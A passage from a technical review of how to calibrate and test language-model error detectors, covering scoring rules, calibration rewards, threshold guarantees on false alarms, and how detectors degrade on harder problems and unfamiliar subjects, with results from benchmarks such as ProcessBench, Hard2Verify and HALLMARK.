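A detector that gave all ten solutions a 50% probability of error would have an ECE of zero, because half of them are faulty, but it would be useless for telling faulty solutions from correct ones. Its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the first detector's. If the first detector had stated 25%, 50% and 75%, its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.20. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but compares methods by their Brier scores.

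Many studies measure the detector's confidence that its own verdict is right. This confidence can be calibrated overall and still be too high on faultless work. Suppose a detector checks five faulty and five faultless solutions, gives each verdict 80% confidence, and gets eight right, so its calibration looks perfect. If both mistakes are false alarms, it was right on all five faulty solutions but on only three of the five faultless ones, which is 60% rather than 80%.

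*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as detectors of faulty citations. Its main test set has 606 faulty references, either invented or wrong in some detail, and 513 genuine ones. In an extreme case, DeepSeek-V3.2's median confidence was 95% whether its verdict was right or wrong. The model was right on 91% of the faulty references but only 30% of the genuine ones, and no confidence threshold could have separated its correct flags from its false alarms.

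A detector that raises few false alarms can still be poorly calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the genuine references but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.297, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 16% and had an ECE of 0.041.

### Three sources of a probability

The first source is the token probability, as in the yes-or-no score described earlier. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on 16,548 labelled steps from ProcessBench, using a model with 27 billion parameters. It ranked the steps well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but its ECE was 0.211. They then used 100 labelled solutions to fit a correction of the form

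new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

This is called Platt scaling. The number b shifts every probability in the same direction, as the base-rate correction does, and a value of a below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. The correction lowered the ECE to 0.015 and the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.058. It left the ranking unchanged, so the model was no better at telling wrong steps from right ones.

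The correction works only on tasks similar to those used to fit it. When Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted one on answers to maths problems, it worsened the same model's calibration in all four other domains tested. A model built by their company did better, but it failed on hard maths problems, where it gave answers an average 72% probability of error, but 83% of them were wrong.

Token probabilities are less informative when a model reasons before its verdict. The model has usually reached a conclusion by the time it writes the verdict, so the probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning was doubtful. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this in a model trained to answer questions, whose token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36.

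A detector can instead state its confidence as a number, which users can obtain from any model. Untrained models tend to state high numbers regardless of the work. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B gave most solutions 10 out of 10, right or wrong. In the citation test, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged at least 94% of the genuine references, with a median stated confidence of 95%.

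Studies disagree about whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better calibrated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a model which of two answers was better, for 490 pairs. The average gap between probability and frequency was 12 points for stated numbers and 27 for token probabilities. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which models trained with reinforcement learning usually did worse with stated numbers. Neither result is about error detection. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be calibrated in one way and not in the other. A developer therefore has to test the source that users will see.

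The third source is the share of repeated runs that flag the work. Nie and colleagues used this share for their thresholds, and Yang and colleagues used it for their weighted votes. It works with any model and allows for reasoning, but 16 runs take 16 times as much compute as one and give only 17 possible scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that most models were best calibrated at about ten runs and tended to become overconfident with more. The share measures how consistently a model reaches a verdict, so a false alarm that recurs in every run gets the highest possible score.

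The strongest of this evidence on error detection favours token probabilities corrected with a small labelled set, but it comes from one benchmark and from a model that judged each step without reasoning first.

### What training does to confidence

Supervised fine-tuning should produce calibrated token probabilities, because it teaches a detector the frequencies in its training examples. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared it with other methods by training Qwen3-4B on the same data with each. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made confidence less reliable. The seven tasks were general, but in three of them the model had to say whether its own answer was correct, which is close to error detection.

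Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts does not train a detector to report doubt. A correct flag gets one point whether the detector states 51% or 99% confidence, and a false alarm gets none in either case. For the detector to learn to state accurate probabilities, the reward has to include a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

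The Brier score is such a rule. If the true probability of an error is p and the detector states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. A penalty equal to the plain distance between q and the outcome looks similar but rewards exaggeration, as this example with p = 70% shows:

| Stated probability | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain distance |
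|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to the usual reward in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right, and the reward is

R = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

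Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence. This is harmless for a detector that returns only a probability of error, because 0% confidence in "no error" means the same as 100% confidence in "error". It matters if the detector must also name the faulty step, because it could name a correct step and state 0% confidence in that answer.

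The logarithmic penalty used in supervised training is also a proper scoring rule, but it does not work in this formula. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. That is less than the zero earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the penalty has to be bounded, as the Brier score is.

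Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, accuracy was 63.0% and the ECE was 0.37. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the ECE was 0.03. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without that analysis.

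The benefit shrank on six other sets of questions, where RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21. That was still better than the model's score before training (0.40) and after ordinary training (0.46), which made calibration worse.

These models judged their own answers, but Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, effectively an error detector, to estimate the probability that a given solution to a problem was right. On maths problems, it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (an area under the curve of 0.78 against 0.67), with the same ECE of 0.10. On other subjects, its area fell to 0.55, barely above chance, and its ECE rose to 0.33, compared with 0.60 and 0.25 for RLCR. A detector's confidence can therefore be almost uninformative on unfamiliar work even if it looks trustworthy on familiar work.

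*Calibrated Reasoning* trained a verifier using reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule. Its ratings then stopped clustering at 10 out of 10 and matched the actual share of correct solutions much more closely. Other papers change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the stated number with a value read from inside the model, which training can adjust directly.

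Another variant could make the share of repeated runs that report an error match the probability that there is one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability that the model gave to that verdict. Suppose an error is 70% likely and the model outputs "error" 90% of the time. "Error" then gets an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and "no error" gets 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training makes "error" less frequent until it appears in 70% of runs. The method needs the model's probability for each verdict, which is easy to read for a one-word answer but hard to calculate after long reasoning.

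### Thresholds with a promised false-alarm rate

A threshold set on faultless work kept out of training does not require calibrated probabilities. The Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians who proposed it in 1933, sets a limit on one kind of mistake and then minimises the other.

If the detector's true false-alarm rate is r, the probability that it flags none of n held-out faultless solutions is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% or more would therefore flag none of the 59 solutions less than one time in 20, so a result of no flags supports a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 faultless solutions and no flags.

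The user can also choose the threshold from these solutions, by setting it at the highest of the 59 scores and flagging only work that scores above it. This is the simplest case of a method that *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) attributes to Tong and colleagues, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm. With more held-out work, a few solutions may score above the threshold. These are the numbers needed for 95% confidence:

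| Held-out solutions above the threshold | Needed for a 5% limit | Needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The smallest set, 59 solutions, is enough for the guarantee, but it sets the threshold higher than necessary, so the detector misses errors it could have caught. With the threshold at the highest of the 59 scores, the true false-alarm rate averages about 1.7%, well under the limit. With 124 solutions and two scores above the threshold, it averages 2.4%.

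Nie and colleagues used this method with 100 valid Putnam solutions and 90% confidence. To limit false alarms to 5%, they could allow only one of those solutions to score above the threshold. This explains why plain voting flagged nothing in their test. At least two of the valid solutions must have been rejected in all 16 runs, which put the threshold at the highest possible score, so no solution could exceed it. The method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch any errors.

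Conformal methods give a weaker guarantee but need less data. For each new piece of work, the user counts the held-out faultless solutions that score at least as high, adds one, and divides by n + 1, where n is the total number of held-out faultless solutions. If the user flags work only when the result is 5% or less, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. Nineteen held-out solutions are enough, because work that scores above all of them gets 1/20, or 5%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends this approach for language models that screen emails and similar text, and notes that ordinary recalibration does not give this guarantee.

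But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 solutions the user might have drawn. For any one set, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the true rate is above 5%. A team that will keep one threshold for months should prefer the stricter method.

Some guarantees, such as the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), instead limit the share of a judge's verdicts that are wrong. When nearly all the work is faulty, this measure, like overall accuracy, can favour a detector that flags everything.

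All these methods assume that later faultless work and the held-out faultless work are drawn at random from the same pool. The base rate of errors can change, because the threshold is set using only faultless work, but a change in the faultless work can break the guarantee. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate in the citation test rose from 41% to 76% on papers published in 2024 and 2025, mostly after its training data ended. Someone who had set a threshold on older papers would have had no warning of this increase.

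The detector can change too. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026 and found that its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, which they attribute to changes in the hosted service. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A team therefore has to set the threshold again after any change to the model, the prompt or the kind of work.

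Wrong labels cause the opposite problem. If one of the 59 "faultless" solutions contains an obvious error, its high score becomes the threshold, and the detector will raise very few false alarms but miss most errors. If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 299 solutions would contain about three mislabelled ones, so someone should check the highest-scoring solutions by hand before using them.

### "Cannot tell" as a third answer

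A detector need not choose between flagging and silence. Take the earlier detector with a d′ of 1.68, which flags 80% of faulty work and 20% of faultless work at a neutral threshold. Suppose it now has two thresholds, and answers "cannot tell" when the evidence falls between them:

| | Flag | Cannot tell | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty work | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| Faultless work | 5% | 37% | 58% |

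If an expert then settles every unclear case correctly, false alarms fall from 20% to 5% and misses from 20% to 7%, but the expert has to read 39% of the work when half of it is faulty. If the user instead accepts every unclear case unread, false alarms are still 5%, but misses rise to 48%. In that case, the third answer does no more than a higher threshold would.

Leaving the unclear cases out of the score hides this. Among the cases with a verdict, the detection rate is 88% (52/59) and the false-alarm rate is 8% (5/63). The detector looks far better than before, although its ability to tell faulty from faultless work has not changed.

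The two thresholds depend on C_check, the loss assigned to an expert's check. "Cannot tell" has the lowest expected loss when the probability of error is between C_check/C_miss and 1 − C_check/C_fa. If a miss and a false alarm each have a loss of 1 and a check has a loss of 0.2, the detector should send work to the expert when the probability is between 20% and 80%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, and an overconfident detector will send the expert too little work.

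The training reward has to make the third answer, "cannot tell", worthwhile. If a right verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses one and "cannot tell" earns zero, abstaining never improves the expected score, because the more likely of the two verdicts is right at least half the time. If a wrong verdict loses four points instead, abstaining gives a higher expected score whenever the detector's confidence in its verdict is below 80%.

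In the citation test, Kim and colleagues' own rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, gave no verdict on 14% of references. It caught 99.2% of the faulty references if the references without a verdict are excluded, but only 82.0% if they are counted as accepted. The false-alarm rate was between 5% and 6% either way, so abstaining mainly hid faulty references that the checker had failed to catch.

Sending the unclear references to a second checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which looked them up in databases, worked much better. The researchers counted any that were still unclear as flagged. Together, the two checkers caught 99.0% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test.

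"Cannot tell" is also the right answer when the evidence is missing. GPT-5.1 with access to the databases tended to flag a reference when any one of them had no record of it, and it flagged 48% of the genuine references. Any single database often lacks real papers, so Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and having a person check the rest.

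## Testing detectors on harder work than they were trained on

A detector's promised false-alarm rate holds only while the kind of error-free work it checks stays the same, and that changes when the problems get harder. Developers mostly train detectors on problems that people can label easily, but need them most for problems that few people can check.

"Harder" can mean that the problem is harder to solve or that the error is harder to see. Solution B solves an easy problem but contains an error that many students overlook. An attempted proof of a famous conjecture might instead divide by zero in its first line, which is an easy error to see in a hard problem. Harder problems mainly raise the false-alarm rate, while less visible errors mainly lower the detection rate.

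### Hard problems and hidden errors

The main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 language models both to write solutions and to judge them. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the paper measured how easy a problem was by the average share of right answers across all 15 models. The models then judged eight of each model's attempts at each problem, four right and four wrong where possible, without seeing the reference answer.

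When the researchers sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, false alarms rose steadily from the easiest group to the hardest in all three subjects. The detection rate showed no clear trend.

This is probably because a detector often solves the problem itself and compares answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and either of the two in the colour Alice moved would work, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o correctly stated that two of the six balls would work, but then calculated the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

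Zhou and colleagues had another model check GPT-4o's verdicts for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, the model found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false alarms. They are therefore a major cause of false alarms, but they don't explain most of them.

A simple model shows why this habit raises false alarms without lowering detection much. Suppose a detector always solves the problem and flags any solution with a different answer. If it solves the problem with probability s, then F = 1 − s. It misses a wrong solution only when it makes the same mistake. If its wrong answers match the solution's wrong answer with probability k, then

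H = 1 − (1 − s)k.

When k = 10% and s falls from 90% to 20%, F rises from 10% to 80% but H falls only from 99% to 92%. Multiple-choice questions are different because they have few wrong answers. With three options, a detector that always picks a wrong option flags every right answer and only half of the wrong ones, which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues explain the below-chance accuracy they found on the hardest reasoning problems this way.

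Difficulty can also affect detection. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before giving their verdicts caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms on easier problems. Many current detectors reason this way, so a test should measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at every level of difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues compared how often detectors flagged wrong solutions by different generators to the same problems. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other detectors also missed more of the stronger generators' errors, while false alarms changed little.

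Weak generators more often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or fail to give an answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted such sums as even. Strong generators tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Wrong reference answers may exaggerate the fall in detection. If the reference is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a detector that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Strong generators produce more of these correct solutions.

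The evidence for the rise in false alarms has a similar weakness, because the study judged solutions only by their final answers. Flawed reasoning more often reaches the right answer on hard problems, so some of the apparent false alarms there may be real errors that the detector caught. To find out whether the rise is real, researchers would need solutions whose reasoning people have checked.

### What ProcessBench showed

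ProcessBench provided such solutions in December 2024. Its problems come from four sets, which are GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competition), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). Each set includes between 193 and 406 solutions with no errors. In the table, the first figure is the false-alarm rate and the second is the share of faulty solutions in which the detector located the first error.

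| Detector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2% / 89% | 5% / 84% | 4% / 80% | 8% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 9% / 70% | 23% / 54% | 42% / 46% | 34% / 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% / 73% | 5% / 43% | 6% / 31% | 10% / 28% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% / 62% | 31% / 44% | 68% / 18% | 58% / 14% |

False alarms still rise with difficulty on solutions whose reasoning people have checked, so wrong labels can't explain the whole trend. But the rise varies greatly between models. GPT-4o flagged about 40% of error-free OlympiadBench solutions, while o1-mini, which reasons at length, flagged about 4%.

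If A is the share of faulty solutions in which the detector locates the first error and B is the share of faultless solutions that it leaves alone, the benchmark's harmonic-mean score is

2AB/(A + B).

The harmonic mean gives a low score to a detector that flags nearly everything. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.1 8B located the first error in 32.0% of faulty solutions but correctly reported no error in only 0.8% of faultless ones. Its score is 2 × 32.0 × 0.8/32.8 = 1.6, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 16.4.

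However, the four levels don't isolate the effect of difficulty. Zheng and colleagues left out the weaker generators at the two olympiad levels, so the errors there may be harder to see. Solutions at those levels are also longer, which gives a detector more steps to choose from when it looks for the first error.

### Hard2Verify and the models of 2026

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) attempt 80 hard, recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts then judged every step of 200 solutions, marking a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error or on a result that the solution didn't properly justify.

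The published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions have no errors. The table converts the results for whole solutions, where a solution counts as flagged if any of its steps is flagged. d′ and c are calculated from the two rates.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Harmonic-mean score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 93.7% | 89.5 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 90.5% | 85.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
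| gpt-oss-120b | 11.9% | 79.7% | 83.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 58.9% | 73.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 16.5% | 28.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scores 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its estimated sensitivity (d′) is the same. It has a much higher threshold for flagging errors. This comparison is rough because Claude Sonnet 4 raised only one false alarm and its d′ has a standard error of about 0.4.

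The weak detectors here approve almost everything. When asked to name the first wrong step, Llama 3.3 70B did so correctly in 1.3% of the faulty solutions and approved 97.6% of the correct ones, for a score of 2.5. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem in ProcessBench, where it flagged almost everything. Since either extreme can produce a low score, the two rates have to be read separately to tell which one caused it.

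Two features of the test probably make detectors more likely to approve solutions. Strong generators make errors that are hard to see, and most of the problems require open-ended solutions such as proofs. A detector that can't follow a proof often has no final answer of its own to check it against.

Knowing which model wrote a solution also helps predict whether it contains an error. Only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are faultless, compared with 38 of the other 128, so a detector could improve its score by recognising Claude's style.

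Scores on Hard2Verify have barely changed since. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used the original prompt with GPT-5.4 and got 85.3 for judging individual steps, against 85.8 for GPT-5. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on whole solutions. The best two were Claude Fable 5.1, whose accuracies on faulty and faultless work averaged 86.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 85.5%. GPT-5 had reached 89.7% a year earlier with a different prompt.

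These figures are only weak evidence that detectors have stopped improving. Misjudging one faultless solution lowers the average accuracy by 1.2 points, and disagreements over the strict standard may limit how high any model can score. Other tests leave more room for improvement. On the university-level proofs of Kong and colleagues, the best score was 65.1 when scoring also counted the reasons for each rejection.

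### Lost skill or a shifted threshold

A detector may raise more false alarms on hard work because it is worse at telling faulty from faultless work there, or because it rates hard work as more likely to contain an error, whether or not it does. For example, a detector might have F = 10% and H = 90% on easy work, but F = 30% on hard work. The table compares these two explanations.

| Work | F, old threshold | H, old threshold | H after refitting to F = 10% |
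|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard: all work looks more suspicious | 30% | 98% | 90% |
| Hard: the two curves overlap more | 30% | 70% | 41% |

If all work looks more suspicious, refitting the threshold solves the problem. If the curves overlap more, the detector has lost skill, and refitting only exchanges false alarms for misses. A test that reports nothing but the false-alarm rate can't tell these cases apart. A full test would work as follows:

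1. Train the detector on easy problems, with plenty of faulty and faultless solutions.
2. Have one generator write the test solutions at every difficulty level. Repeat the test with a stronger generator to measure the effect of less visible errors.
3. Measure both rates at each level with the threshold from the easy work.
4. Refit the threshold on separate hard solutions, aiming for the original false-alarm rate, and measure both rates again.
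5. Train a second detector on hard problems and test it on the same solutions.

The second detector is needed because hard work may be difficult to judge however a detector is trained. If the second detector does no better than the first, the first detector's loss of skill is not a failure of transfer.

If the researcher uses the same generator for easy and hard problems, one that makes enough errors on the easy problems may rarely solve the hard ones. The researcher then needs many attempts per problem, as Zhou and colleagues had. Some of the right answers to hard problems will also be lucky guesses, so someone has to read the reasoning.

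The detector must also be allowed to reason at sufficient length. On Hard2Verify, more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A length limit that is ample for easy problems could cut off the detector's reasoning on hard ones, and the resulting failures would look like a drop in skill. Researchers should therefore count unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones.

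Zheng and colleagues ran part of this test on Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model that scores every step. With a threshold chosen on GSM8K, its harmonic-mean score was 70.8 on GSM8K and 22.9 on OlympiadBench. Refitting the threshold on OlympiadBench raised the score there to 27.1, recovering four of the 48 points lost. It also cut false alarms from 68% to 52%, still three times the rate on GSM8K.

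Most of the decline therefore had causes other than the threshold. The four points are an upper limit on the threshold's contribution, because the researchers refitted it on the test solutions. The generators also changed between the levels, so harder problems can't account for all of the remaining decline.

Training data can cause a threshold shift if difficulty predicts the label. Among the proofs Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected from several sources, 75% were faulty in a set of problems chosen mostly for their difficulty, compared with 6% in another large set. For a detector that recognised the source, the starting odds of an error would be about fifty times higher in the first set than in the second. It could learn to flag proofs because the problem looks hard. The researchers prevented this by balancing faulty and faultless proofs within each source, which is safer than balancing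 only the total.

SCRIT appears to do worse on correct solutions to harder maths problems, but it was tested without refitting the threshold, so the cause could be either a shifted threshold or lost skill. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats readiness to reject as a separate tendency and adjusts it by steering the model's internal activations. This could correct a shifted threshold without retraining, but restoring lost skill probably requires training on harder examples.

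### Detectors trained on easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) first made the case for training on easy work. People can label easy tasks reliably, so a model trained on those labels might be able to judge tasks that people can't. The researchers used such models to choose among solutions to harder problems and to supply rewards for training.

Later work supports this. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained a verifier on easy and medium problems and used it to weight the votes of candidate answers. The weighted vote chose the right answer for 46.2% of hard problems, compared with 42.9% for a plain majority vote. But adding hard problems to the training data raised its accuracy to 53.4%.

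Testing whether a detector can pick the best answer is a poor measure of false alarms, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. A detector could pass every test of this kind and still flag all error-free work on hard problems. For example, if a detector gives three solutions to a hard problem error probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, and only the first is right, it picks the right solution but also flags it at a threshold of 50%.

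Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested verdicts directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B in the same way on two datasets. One was PRM800K, in which people labelled the steps of solutions to competition problems. The other contained proofs that a model had written in both ordinary language and Lean, a language that a computer can check. The labels came from checking the Lean versions, and the detector saw only the ordinary-language versions.

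| Training data | ProcessBench (harmonic mean) | Hard2Verify (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 37.1 |
| PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 |
| Lean-labelled proofs | 74.9 | 72.8 |

Training on PRM800K helped on the much harder Hard2Verify, though less than training on proofs. Some of the gain may come only from better formatting, since the untrained model scored below chance and unreadable answers counted as wrong. The two sets differ in style, authors, and labelling as well as difficulty, so the ten-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone.

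A third test shows more clearly what went wrong. The detector trained on PRM800K accepted 79% of a set of olympiad proofs, although only about 30% were fully correct, and its average accuracy was 57.0%. If nearly all its answers were readable, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 11% and a detection rate of only about 25%. Its d′ would be about 0.6, so refitting the threshold could not have made it a good detector of errors in these proofs.

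Detectors also seem to transfer poorly to stronger generators. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Some of that drop may be unavoidable because strong models' errors are harder to see, but a developer who trains a detector on last year's generator should still expect it to miss more errors on this year's. Nie and colleagues' trained validator likewise improved much less on research-level problems than on competition problems.

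### Uncertain labels on the hardest work

One objection to all these tests is that labels are least reliable on the hardest work. The ProcessBench annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, even with a reference solution. Among the error-free solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three annotators agreed on 96% at the grade-school level and 80% on Omni-MATH. For solutions with errors, where they also had to agree on the first wrong step, the figures were 67% and 48%.

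Labels based on final answers are much worse. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind right answers to 195 hard geometry problems, without telling it which answers were right. It accepted 12, rejected 181 and was unsure about two. People agreed with all 20 verdicts they reviewed, but 20 is too few to establish GPT-5.4's accuracy on the whole set. If its rejections are correct, a perfect detector of bad reasoning would appear to have a false-alarm rate of at least 93% when scored against those labels.

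People can label solutions carefully, but it is slow. For Hard2Verify, grading one solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grade took another hour. Only 42 of 200 solutions in Hard2Verify were faultless. At that rate, finding the 59 faultless solutions needed to support a false-alarm rate below 5% would mean grading about 280 solutions, which would take about 420 hours before any review.

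Formal checking is a cheaper source of faultless work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge a sample of proofs without seeing their Lean-based labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled faulty. A proof can fail in Lean because of how the model wrote the code, even when the mathematics is sound. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the code, but in each of the two largest remaining kinds, Claude still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

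Lean labels therefore seem much better for measuring false alarms than for measuring detection. They can still be wrong if the ordinary-language proof doesn't match the Lean version, or if the auditor missed an error in a proof it accepted. Experts should read the supposedly faultless proofs that a detector flags, along with a random sample of those it doesn't. If they read only the flagged proofs, they would find apparent false alarms that were actually correct, but not the errors the detector missed.

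Reliable labels can also come from problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. A computer can check a completed sudoku at once, however hard the puzzle was. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models also judge such puzzles unusually well relative to how well they solve them. A detector's low false-alarm rate on sudoku would therefore be weak evidence that it would raise few false alarms on proofs, which have no such quick check.

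## Testing detectors on subjects they were not trained on

A detector can perform worse on a new subject even when the work it checks is no harder. Most detectors are trained on mathematics or code, where labels are relatively easy to obtain, but people also want to use them to check medical advice, contracts and scientific papers. The underlying language model was trained on text about all these subjects, but nobody has trained it to judge work in them.

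### What carries over and what does not

Some checks apply in every subject. For example, a total that doesn't match its parts is an error in a contract as much as in a proof, so a detector that has learned to add up the parts can find the error in either. CriticGPT also helped people find problems in work other than code.

A detector's readiness to object may carry over to new subjects more easily than its ability to tell errors from correct work. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, shifted thresholds transferred more reliably than gains in sensitivity.

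Detectors trained on one subject work poorly on others. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect errors in the model's reasoning. On school science questions, probes trained on such questions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 to 0.69, while probes trained on maths reached only 0.54 to 0.55, little better than guessing. Damani and colleagues' classifier also fell to 0.55 outside maths.

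Each subject also has its own conventions about what counts as an error. In *What Counts as a Mistake?*, Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2026) studied people reciting the Quran from memory. They compared transcripts with the text and marked 162 places to judge. In 73 of these, a listener would have had nothing to correct, for example because the reciter had repeated a phrase after a breath or the transcript used an accepted spelling.

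Coding agents then used a guide and 20 worked examples to write programs that find and classify these places. Six of the programs found almost all of them, but misclassified accepted spellings in 44 of 72 judgements (12 spellings, each judged by six programs), mostly as mistakes. On passages with nothing to mark, they raised only three false alarms in 1,398 judgements. A test that used only those passages would have missed most of the problem. Error-free test material should therefore include things that look wrong to an outsider but that specialists accept.

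The kind of mistake a verifier makes also changes with the subject. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), excessive caution caused 41% of a verifier's mistakes on scientific claims and 25% of its mistakes in maths. On scientific claims, the verifier tended to answer "not supported" unless the evidence explicitly stated every part of the claim. Both percentages are shares of all mistakes, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for either subject.

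According to *Checking the Checkers*, rule-based programs that compare an answer with a reference wrongly reject 7–14% of correct maths answers on average, but 42–65% of correct answers to general science questions. These programs are much cruder than trained detectors, and often fail because of differences in wording or notation. Still, a false-alarm rate measured only on maths would have badly underestimated their rate on science.

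### The same reviewers on two kinds of paper

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three copies with planted errors. Each altered copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between two sections. The 357 planted errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

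The table shows five of the twelve systems. All five used the same detailed instructions or a version of them. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs, and Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with automatic checks.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found: astrophysics → machine learning | Flags on clean copies judged false: astrophysics → machine learning |
|---|---|---|
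| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% → 51% | 5.6% → 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% → 72% | 5.2% → 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% → 81% | 3.4% → 13.0% |
| Claude Code | 61% → 73% | 3.5% → 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 71% → 77% | 2.8% → 4.0% |

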